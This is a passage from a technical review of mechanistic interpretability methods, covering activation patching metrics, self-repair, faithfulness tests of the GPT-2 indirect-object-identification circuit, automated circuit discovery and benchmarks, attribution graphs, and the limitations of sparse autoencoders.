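The choice has large effects. Zhang and Nanda detected at most one of the three name movers when they corrupted only the second "John", but they detected all three with nearly every variant of the method when they corrupted the two names in the opening clause.

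Zhang and Nanda also compared swapping names with adding random noise to the embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token. Adding noise doesn't require a second prompt, but it can put the model in a state it never normally enters. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the right name 0.58 of their attention. After a swap, they attended to the new right name in the same way, but after noise they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. This recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (a score of 1.04), but only about half after noise (0.49).

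The same comparison weakened a well-known result about where models recall facts. Earlier work had added noise to prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and found that the effects of restoring MLPs peaked in the early-middle layers. Zhang and Nanda found that in GPT-2 XL this peak was barely visible when they swapped the subject instead, and two to five times as high when they added noise. The earlier work had also patched several neighbouring layers together, which typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects. Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that the original finding was an illusion, and on some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper peak.

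The choice of metric also affects which components a patching experiment detects. GPT-2 small has two negative name movers, heads that reduce the model's preference for the correct name. In the swapped-name experiment, the corrupted run gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, too little to stand out from the other heads. Both heads stood out when the effect was measured by logit difference, which has no such floor.

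Logit difference can also mislead when a patch damages the model. Suppose the corrupted run scores "Mary" 14 and "John" 15, and the patch lowers both to 10. The logit difference rises from −1 to 0, a recovery of 25% on the earlier scale, although the patch made "Mary" less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda still trust logit difference most, but advise checking the separate logits and computing several metrics, which takes almost no extra compute once the runs are done. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, add that researchers should use several prompt distributions and report how the outcome varies.

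### When other components compensate

Even a well-chosen ablation can make an important component look minor. McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's effect in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer is ablated and everything after it responds. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, which is surprising because ablating a layer should also disrupt the layers after it.

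They traced the gap to changes in later layers. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, which they called the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's score also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that directly adds 2.0 to the logit would reduce it by only 0.6. The model had been trained without dropout, the practice of randomly disabling parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the general explanation for these changes.

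It is tempting to picture a spare part that switches on when the main one fails. Ahmad and colleagues offer a simpler account. They identified one or two neurons in each of four models that carried just over half of the true-or-false verdict, varied the strength of that signal, and measured what later components contributed. Between the normal and the reversed signal, the contributions were close to a straight line:

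contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the position on the scale described above, and "own" and γ are constants for each component. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. In the intact model, where λ is 1, the component contributes −2 and so opposes the verdict. An ablation that brings λ to 0 changes the contribution to +1. Someone who compares only these two runs would think a backup had activated, but the component follows the same rule in both. The ablation removed the signal, and with it the component's opposition to that signal.

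Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at two others fairly well. This is good evidence that much apparent repair is already present in the intact model. Their broader claim, that self-repair has a single explanation, is less secure because they studied one task and chose components whose output weights favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsity. On IOI, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the rule.

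To find backup components, researchers can measure components again after removing the main ones. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches for components whose effects grow when a given set of others is removed. In the IOI circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were removed. But three other heads that Wang and colleagues had classed as backups had about the same effect with or without the name movers. The two teams used different ablations and effect measures, which may explain the disagreement.

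Compensation also isn't universal, or at least isn't always easy to find. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for a second circuit after removing the first and recovered almost nothing in any of four models. The search relied on gradient estimates, which can miss backups. If a head raises the answer directly while a later component offsets that effect, the two parts of the gradient largely cancel. *Conditional Co-Ablation* cites two corrections for such distortions, GradDrop and GIM.

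### Does a measured effect carry over?

Researchers often measure each attention head's effect separately and then combine the results to explain how the heads work together. This assumes that a head's effect stays the same when another head changes. Kadu and colleagues show that single patches generally can't test this assumption.

Suppose an earlier head's output changes by a from its clean value and a later head's output changes by b, and that changing a normally makes b equal 2a. Two possible rules for the resulting change in the logit difference are b and b + a(b − 2a). The extra term is zero if the researcher patches only the earlier head, because b equals 2a, and also if the researcher patches only the later head, because a is zero. The rules therefore agree whenever only one head is patched, but they can differ when both are. If the researcher sets a to 1 and holds b at 0, the first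 rule gives 0 and the second gives −2.

Researchers can therefore test this by running the missing combinations. Kadu and colleagues replaced the output of an S-inhibition head in GPT-2 small and checked whether forcing a given output on a name mover head still had the same effect. In the median run, the effect changed by 2.6% of its typical size, although the largest change within a run was typically about 17%. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small change. The comparison with control heads was inconclusive because most of the controls' changes were too close to numerical noise.

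These changes are far smaller than the interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found, but the experiments differ. Kadu and colleagues changed one earlier head, whereas switching between a clean and a corrupted prompt changes nearly everything around the name mover. Kadu and colleagues also held the name mover's output fixed, so their test excludes the main way S-inhibition heads work, which is by changing where the name movers attend and therefore what they output.

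## When is a circuit a faithful account of a behaviour?

Wang and colleagues proposed a 26-head circuit for the IOI task, with seven classes of attention heads that include the S-inhibition heads and name movers. If this circuit explains the behaviour, the model's other 118 heads should contribute little, and the 26 should pass information to one another in the way described. Researchers have studied this circuit more than any other in a language model, and it does well on some tests and badly on others.

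### Tracing the circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one component passes to another without changing its other connections. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a prompt containing three unrelated names. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference most, and the team called these heads name movers. They then patched the paths from earlier heads into the name movers' queries, found the S-inhibition heads, and repeated the step from there.

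| Class | Heads | Role when the prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
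| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to a name and lower its score |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are ablated |

They tested some of these roles separately. To check that name movers copy names in general, they computed what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found that the S-inhibition heads carry one signal for which name is repeated and another for where it first appeared, and that the position signal matters more. The model therefore seems to work partly by avoiding a position, not just by ruling out a name.

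The account covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running as usual, although the model can't do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are ablated.

They also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model detects repeated names, repeating the right name should cause errors, so they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone wasn't the cause. This is good evidence against the rival procedure "output the name that is not the subject of the last clause", which the change would not affect. It doesn't show that these particular 26 heads detect the repetition.

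### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues scored the circuit on three criteria. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model, and C the circuit, with every head outside it ablated (set to its mean activation on prompts with three unrelated names). "\ K" means the heads in a set K are ablated too.

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

incompleteness for a set K = |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

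minimality score of a head v = |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

The faithfulness gap was 0.46. Since the full model's logit difference is 3.56, the circuit retained 87% of it.

A circuit should also be complete, because a faithful circuit can omit half the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer and either is enough. A circuit containing only one route is perfectly faithful. But if researchers ablate that route in both the circuit and the full model, the circuit fails while the model still produces the answer through the other route. In a complete circuit, every such ablation has about the same effect as in the full model.

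Checking completeness fully would require testing every subset of the circuit's 26 heads, about 67 million in total. Wang and colleagues tested random subsets and whole classes of heads and found small gaps. But a greedy search, which adds heads to K one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found sets with gaps of up to 3.09. That is 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is clearly incomplete.

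To test minimality, they looked for a set K for each head that made the head's contribution visible. Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This standard is lenient because the researcher chooses K separately for each head and 1% is a small effect.

They also scored a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. The main argument for the larger circuit is that the simpler one was less complete when tested on random subsets, but the greedy search found equally large gaps in both.

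### Causal scrubbing and loss recovered

Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests what the heads inside a circuit supposedly pass on, which ablating everything outside the circuit does not. The researcher first states which property of the input each component responds to, then replaces every activation that could change without affecting that property.

For example, suppose the hypothesis is that a duplicate token head passes on only the position of the first "John". The researcher can then replace the head's output with its output on a prompt about Anna and Tom, as long as the repeated name first appears in the same position. If the hypothesis gives a component no role, its replacement output can come from any prompt. If the hypothesis is right, the model's behaviour should stay the same when all these swaps are made at once.

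The full procedure makes the swaps separately along each path from input to output. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) calls this often intractable in practice, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

It is also a much harder test to pass. When Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to the IOI circuit and let the MLPs act along its paths, the model kept about 50% of its logit difference. When they preserved only direct interactions between heads inside the circuit, it kept 22%. In both runs the spread across prompts was larger than the average. The 87% figure therefore depends on letting the circuit's heads use information that isn't part of the explanation.

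Researchers often summarise such tests as the share of the model's loss recovered. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, measured in nats. Suppose random guessing has a loss of 10 nats, the model has 2.1, and the model has 2.6 after everything outside the explanation is scrubbed:

loss recovered = (10 − 2.6) / (10 − 2.1) = 7.4 / 7.9 ≈ 93.7%

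The explanation recovers 93.7% of the loss, but a model a hundredth or a thousandth of the size might reach the same loss of 2.6 unaided. The probability of the typical correct token has fallen from about 12% to 7%. The percentage is high because random guessing is a weak baseline, and most of the 7.9-nat improvement over it comes from regularities that small models also learn. If a behaviour appears only in the most capable models, an explanation could score this well and leave that behaviour out entirely. It would help if researchers also reported how large an ordinary model needs to be to reach the same loss.

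### Automating the search

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have automated it. Most of the algorithms treat the model as a graph, with an edge from each component to every later component that reads its output.

ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) works backwards from the output. For each edge, it replaces the activation with its value from a corrupted prompt, measures how much the output distribution changes, and deletes the edge if the change is below a threshold. This is slow for large models because each edge needs its own run.

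Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the gradient estimate from attribution patching to edges, so it is just as fast and has the same kind of error. The researcher keeps the edges with the largest scores.

The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, moves the input from corrupted to clean in K small steps and averages the gradients. If a₀, a₁, …, a_K are the activations on an edge along the way, and ∇Mₖ is the gradient of the metric at step k, then

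EAP-IG score = (a_K − a₀) · (1/K) Σₖ ∇Mₖ

where k runs from 0 to K − 1. This gives every step equal weight, although the activation may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, proposed CEAP, which weights each gradient by how far the activation moved in that step:

CEAP score = Σₖ (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ) · ∇Mₖ

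Suppose the activation goes from 0 to 3 to 4 in two steps, and the metric rises by 2 per unit until the activation reaches 3, then stays flat. The true effect is 6. CEAP gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6, while EAP-IG gives 4 × (2 + 0)/2 = 4. Wu and colleagues proved that when separate branches are simply added together, CEAP always ranks them by the size of their true effects, and that EAP-IG sometimes doesn't.

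### How the test changes the score

These algorithms and the scores of the circuits they produce all depend on the choice of ablation. Miller and colleagues list six choices, including whether to ablate whole components or single edges, which replacement value to use, and whether to ablate at every token position. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same combination of choices.

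They then rescored the IOI circuit under different combinations. Ablating edges gave much higher scores than ablating whole heads. Replacing activations with those from another prompt gave lower scores than using the mean, as did ablating at every position rather than specific ones. Wang and colleagues had described specific edges at specific positions, so the combination closest to their hypothesis ablates all other edges and positions. Under that test the median score was well over 100%, which means the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the full model did.

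A circuit's faithfulness score even depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after computing the percentage. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.5, averaging first gives 2.25 / 2.25 = 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they reversed the order.

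Averaging first also hides variation between prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of per cent. Wu and colleagues have since found that, in their experiments, most of the extreme scores came from prompts where the full model's effect was close to zero. For example, if the corrupted and clean prompts differ by 0.001 in the full model and by 0.021 in the circuit, the circuit scores 2,100%, although its effect is only 0.02 larger than the full model's. This makes the outliers much less worrying, but it doesn't fully explain the ordinary spread.

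Better measurement can't settle some of the disagreement between ablations, because each ablation tests something different. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge belongs in the circuit, but copying the activation from another prompt preserves it, so the edge can be left out. ACDC and two other algorithms had seemed to fail on this model and another like it, but they recovered both circuits perfectly once the reference circuits were based on the same kind of ablation the algorithms used.

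### Testing circuits against strict and random alternatives

A faithfulness score doesn't come with a pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore turned the criteria into statistical tests. Their three strict tests ask whether:

- the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt;
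- the model's score becomes unrelated to its original score once the circuit is removed;
- every edge in the circuit matters more than edges added at random.

Two circuits in compiled transformers passed all three tests. The IOI circuit and a GPT-2 small circuit for choosing a later year both failed all three. A circuit for continuing repeated text in a small transformer passed the last two.

These tests are probably too strict to settle whether an explanation is useful. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail the first test. Passing either of the first two tests is also ambiguous. It means only that the test found no difference or no dependence, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss a real one.

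The IOI circuit did much better against random circuits, and was significantly more faithful than random ones containing 90% of the model's edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its edges with little loss of faithfulness. A head can matter even if several of its connections don't, so this doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' minimality result, which concerned heads and allowed other heads to be ablated first.

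### Would new data give the same circuit?

A discovery algorithm always returns a circuit, but it may return a different one when the data are resampled. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled each dataset 100 times, ran EAP-IG on every version, and compared the circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.561 across their models and tasks, about the overlap between two 100-edge circuits that share 72 edges (72/128).

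Part of the variation comes from the model. When Méloux and colleagues measured each edge's effect exactly in GPT-2 small, the effect typically varied between prompts by about half its mean. EAP's estimates varied by more than their mean. The researchers suggest treating a circuit as stable only if its average Jaccard index under resampling is above 0.8, a threshold they call tentative.

The algorithm's settings also mattered. On a task about choosing later years in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 edges with a Jaccard index of 0.086, or three shared edges. Given the difference in size, the index could not have exceeded 0.36. The two circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts, so faithfulness gave little reason to choose between them.

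Many of the circuits in this study were small and not very faithful. Those for IOI in the same model had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. The instability may be less severe for circuits large enough to do the task.

To test whether a better scoring method makes circuits more stable, Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a larger set. Across samples, the circuits from CEAP overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more. Some of the instability therefore comes from the scoring method and can be reduced.

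Differences in wording may be harder to handle. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and the circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. They also found that circuits depended on the template in IOI and the year task. Méloux and colleagues had reported a fairly high Jaccard index of 0.799 under paraphrasing, but they did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, and they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets.

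From this, Wu and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to find one comprehensive circuit for a task, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, which comes mostly from two small models and compares individual edges. Different edges could implement the same algorithm. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that a circuit found on one template needs testing on others before anyone calls it the circuit for the task.

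### Error bounds for an evaluator who looks early

Resampling measures how much a circuit changes. Researchers also need to know how precisely they have measured a given circuit's score. An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that they fixed the number of tests in advance. In practice, they may check the score every hundred prompts and stop once the interval is entirely above 90%, which makes a good result by chance more likely.

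*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has a 95% probability of containing the true average in every interval. The researcher can therefore stop testing at any time with a valid interval. The margin is wider, however: for scores between 0 and 1, a simple sequence has a margin of 0.070 after 2,000 tests, compared with 0.030 for a simple interval when the number of tests is fixed in advance.

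A more efficient version uses imaginary bets. For each possible value of the true average, a gambler starts with one unit and bets against that value at fair odds. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the method rules out a value once the gambler reaches 20. When scores vary little, it rules out wrong values quickly. On the IOI circuits, it cut the margin after 2,000 tests to about 0.005.

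The method also lets evaluators use early failures to choose later tests. Suppose an intervention should make up 1% of the tests, but early failures lead the evaluator to choose it 4% of the time. Each of its results then gets a weight of 1/4, so the weighted average still estimates the original quantity. A fixed share of tests always follows the original proportions, which stops any weight from becoming very large.

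Asiaee tested five IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads. All recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the clean behaviour on average, and 102 tests were enough to certify at least 90% recovery for the 13-head circuit. These bounds are precise, but even three heads can score well because the test copies the circuit's clean activations into a corrupted run while the rest of the model keeps working. The test also counts any recovery above 100% as 100%, which hides overshooting. As Asiaee notes, the method certifies a chosen metric and can't show that the metric captures the mechanism.

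### A shared benchmark

Because the score depends on so many choices, comparing discovery methods requires using the same choices for all of them. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to do this. It uses four tasks: IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, plus a small model trained to contain a known IOI circuit. Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual, and the final scores come from a private test set.

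In the circuit track, a method must supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. For each one, f is the share of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers, relative to a model with everything ablated. There are two summary scores:

CPR = average of f over all sizes

CMD = average of |1 − f| over all sizes

The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the relevant score for deciding whether a circuit is a faithful account, because it measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the model's. Lower is better. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) instead measures how well the circuit does the task. A circuit that recovers 140% of the model's logit difference therefore raises CPR above what a perfect match would give, but it also adds 0.4 to the CMD.

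Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and methods that learn which edges to mask did best. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, then reported results for eight new methods from three teams. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods, and another discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples. Some of the CMD scores were:

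| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Averaged methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |
| Sign-stable edges | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

IOI in GPT-2 small is now too easy to distinguish the good methods from one another. Scores vary more on the harder cases, and no method is best on every case. A third team's method, which scores whole paths, got 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.57 on IOI in Qwen-2.5. These standings are from November 2025, and the leaderboard has stayed open since.

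The averaged methods also had the best CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small, at 2.43. On average, those circuits preferred the right answer more than twice as strongly as the full model did, presumably because they left out components that oppose the right answer. They can't be the circuits that scored 0.03 on CMD, because that score requires faithfulness to stay close to 1, and theirs averaged 2.43.

Methods can also be checked on the model with a known circuit, where the score is the probability that a method ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge outside it. EAP-IG on inputs scored 0.71, slightly below the 0.73 of plain EAP, although it usually matched or beat EAP on CMD for IOI. A circuit that closely matches the model's behaviour therefore does not necessarily contain the right edges.

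The benchmark's other track concerns causal variables, such as which answer position a model has chosen. A method must find where the model represents the variable, and swapping the variable's value between two runs must change the output as predicted. Distributed alignment search, which learns from labelled examples which directions to swap, did best in Mueller and colleagues' tests. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons. One team entered this track of the shared task, and Arad and colleagues report large gains from the team's low-dimensional and non-linear projections.

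### Attribution graphs

A list of edges between heads and MLPs doesn't show what information passes along those edges. Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, use features as nodes instead of heads and MLPs. Anthropic used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers first train a replacement for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but its features read from the residual stream at one layer and predict what the MLPs in that layer and later ones will add. Because the predictions are imperfect, the researchers add an error term for each prompt at every layer and position, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. They also fix the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The replacement then gives exactly the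 same output as the model on that prompt, and the direct effects of earlier features on a later one are additive.

This exact match is not evidence for the explanation, because the error terms fill in whatever the features miss. Suppose a feature receives a total input of 2.0, of which 1.2 comes from other features, 0.3 from the words of the prompt and 0.5 from error terms. Error terms have no incoming edges, so the graph leaves a quarter of the input unexplained. If the important step happened there, the route shown in the graph may have played only a minor part.

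Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out how the model computes them. On IOI, a graph with fixed attention could show information about "Mary" reaching the output, but not how the S-inhibition heads made the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John", which is most of what needs explaining.

Researchers check a graph by intervening in the original model, where attention and the real MLPs can respond. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph has a route from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". Suppressing the Texas features should make "Austin" less likely and weaken the later features on that route. Replacing them with features for California should make "Sacramento" more likely than "Austin". If both predictions hold, that is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step.

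Such an experiment tests the routes in the graph, and it can succeed even if the model also uses a route hidden in the error terms. A graph also describes only one prompt. To claim that the model generally answers such questions in two steps, researchers would need to repeat the interventions on many prompts, chosen before seeing which ones produce readable graphs.

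## Do sparse autoencoders find the features a model uses?

The features in an attribution graph come from a learned dictionary, so any fault in the dictionary carries over to the graph. The most common way to learn a dictionary is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Many of the resulting features look meaningful to people, but the model doesn't necessarily use them, and the standard SAE scores can't show which ones it uses.

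### From an activation to a dictionary and back

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of numbers z, most of them zero, and the decoder uses the list to rebuild the activation as x̂:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training determines W, b, c and the unit-length directions d₁ to dₘ. Chris Potts's *Methodological disaster zone* treats each direction as a candidate feature and z as showing which features are active and how strongly. In GPT-2 small, x has 768 numbers and the dictionary might have 24,576 directions.

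With so many more directions than dimensions, there are endless ways to rebuild any activation exactly. The training loss therefore includes a penalty on the active entries:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The penalty makes the SAE underestimate strong features and miss weak ones. Suppose an activation contains a single feature of strength a, and the dictionary has the right direction for it. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2, or at 0 if that is negative. If λ is 0.4, a feature of strength 2 is reconstructed as 1.8, and a feature of strength 0.15 is set to 0. A larger λ leaves fewer active entries to interpret but loses more of the activation. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries. This avoids the shrinkage, but k is the same for every token, however much information the token's activation holds.

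An ordinary transcoder is the single-layer version of the cross-layer transcoder used to build attribution graphs. It predicts one MLP's output from that MLP's input, so each entry describes a step of computation. The entry's encoder weights determine when it activates, and its decoder direction is what it adds to the output. This makes transcoders better suited than sparse autoencoders to tracing circuits, although a transcoder can still compute the right output in a different way from the MLP.

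### What the usual scores leave out

Researchers usually report three scores. L0 is the average number of active entries per token. The fraction of variance unexplained is the squared reconstruction error divided by the activations' total variance, so a value of 0.2 means the SAE fails to reconstruct a fifth of the variance. Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when x̂ replaces x.

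Loss recovered makes SAEs look better than they are because its usual baseline is very weak, the same problem described earlier for circuits. In 2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. This estimate was for an SAE at one layer, but a circuit of SAE features needs SAEs at several. In the replies, Leo Gao supported measuring the damage in compute, while Neel Nanda pointed out that this is difficult because it needs a good scaling curve for the model.

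Even perfect scores wouldn't show that an SAE has found the features a model uses, because SAE training rewards reconstructing activations regardless of how later layers use them. Suppose a model represents colour and shape separately, and every input is red or blue and either a square or a circle. A dictionary with entries for red, blue, square and circle needs two active entries per input. A dictionary with entries for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle reconstructs the activations equally well with only one, so the sparsity penalty favours it. But if later layers respond to red regardless of shape, the first dictionary describes the model better.

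Intervening is more informative because adding or removing an entry's direction can show whether it affects the output. But in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that steering's effect varies widely between inputs, and that it fails or causes side effects on some. They add that several features can appear to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to identify the real cause.

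### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, a broad entry often splits into several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, an entry for words that start with L might become one entry for capital L and another for lower-case l. Splitting is fairly harmless if the narrow entries together cover everything the broad one did, but it means the number of "features" depends on the size of the dictionary.

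Feature absorption is a more serious problem. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it using the task of identifying a word's first letter, where the right answer is always known. They trained probes to find the direction for each letter, then looked for SAE entries that detected the same letters. An entry that seemed to mean "starts with L" would fail to activate on certain L-words, with no obvious pattern. On those words, a more specific entry was active instead, and its direction included the missing first-letter information.

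This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose the activation for "lion" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, "starts with L" and "lion". If the dictionary has a separate entry for each direction, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single "lion" entry that points halfway between them can reconstruct the same activation, since every "lion" starts with L. Its strength is √2 ≈ 1.41, so the penalty is lower, and the "starts with L" entry can stay at zero.

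The "starts with L" entry now means "starts with L, except for lion and some other words". People usually look at the examples where an entry is most active, so they would miss these exceptions. A monitor built on a single entry for some harmful topic could have similar gaps. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they examined, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity didn't remove it.

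One partial remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries together. The first few thousand entries must reconstruct the activation on their own, and so must each larger group that contains them. If the entry for "lion" is only in a larger group, the smaller group still needs an entry for words starting with L that responds to "lion".

### Would a second dictionary have the same entries?

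If an SAE discovers the model's own features, training it again should recover most of them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights, and matched their dictionary entries by how similar their directions were. For dictionaries of about 131,000 entries trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the entries had a counterpart under another seed. TopK SAEs were less stable across seeds than SAEs trained with the sparsity penalty above, even at equal sparsity.

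The other 70% could still be meaningful, because the model might have far more features than the dictionary has entries, and each run might find a different selection. If so, no single dictionary is a complete list, and the absence of an entry for deception, for example, is very weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) added entries from a larger SAE's dictionary to a smaller one and measured how the reconstruction error changed. A fall in error means the entry carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, while a rise means it duplicates something already there. About a third of the larger dictionary's entries carried information missing from the smaller one.

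Larger dictionaries do not always divide features into smaller units either. When Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, it split many of them into parts. The direction for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These parts might be more useful to a researcher studying how the model handles scientists than to one looking for mentions of Einstein. Leask and colleagues concluded that the right dictionary depends on the question. This is sensible advice, but it means giving up the idea that SAEs reveal one natural set of units.

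An SAE's features also depend on the text it is trained on. In a case that Lee and colleagues describe, training the SAE on chats instead of web pages changed whether its features captured a model's refusals.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an SAE trained on it can't find learned features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs from trained Pythia models of many sizes with SAEs from versions whose weights they had randomised in several ways. In many settings, the SAEs from randomised models scored about as well on reconstruction and on automated interpretability, where a language model describes a dictionary entry and another test checks whether the description predicts the entry's activity.

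The result is less surprising than it sounds, because a random transformer still gives each word its own vector. Its activations therefore still contain the word "cat" in some form, and a dictionary entry that is active on "cat" is very easy to describe. A reply in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, a discussion of the finding, pointed out that all three of the sampled random-network features that Heap and colleagues displayed were about single tokens. The reply accepted the results as valid but attributed part of them to the method of automatic description. The check therefore gives much more reason to doubt the scores than to doubt every dictionary that scored well. Heap and colleagues recommend routine random baselines and better measures of how abstract a feature is, since an entry that tracks sarcasm would be harder to get from a random network than one that tracks "cat".

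Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised the dictionary instead. Their baselines constrained either the feature directions or the activation patterns to random values, and training could adjust only the rest. The baselines came very close to ordinary SAEs:

| Test | Random baseline | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
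| Probing with a few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing a behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

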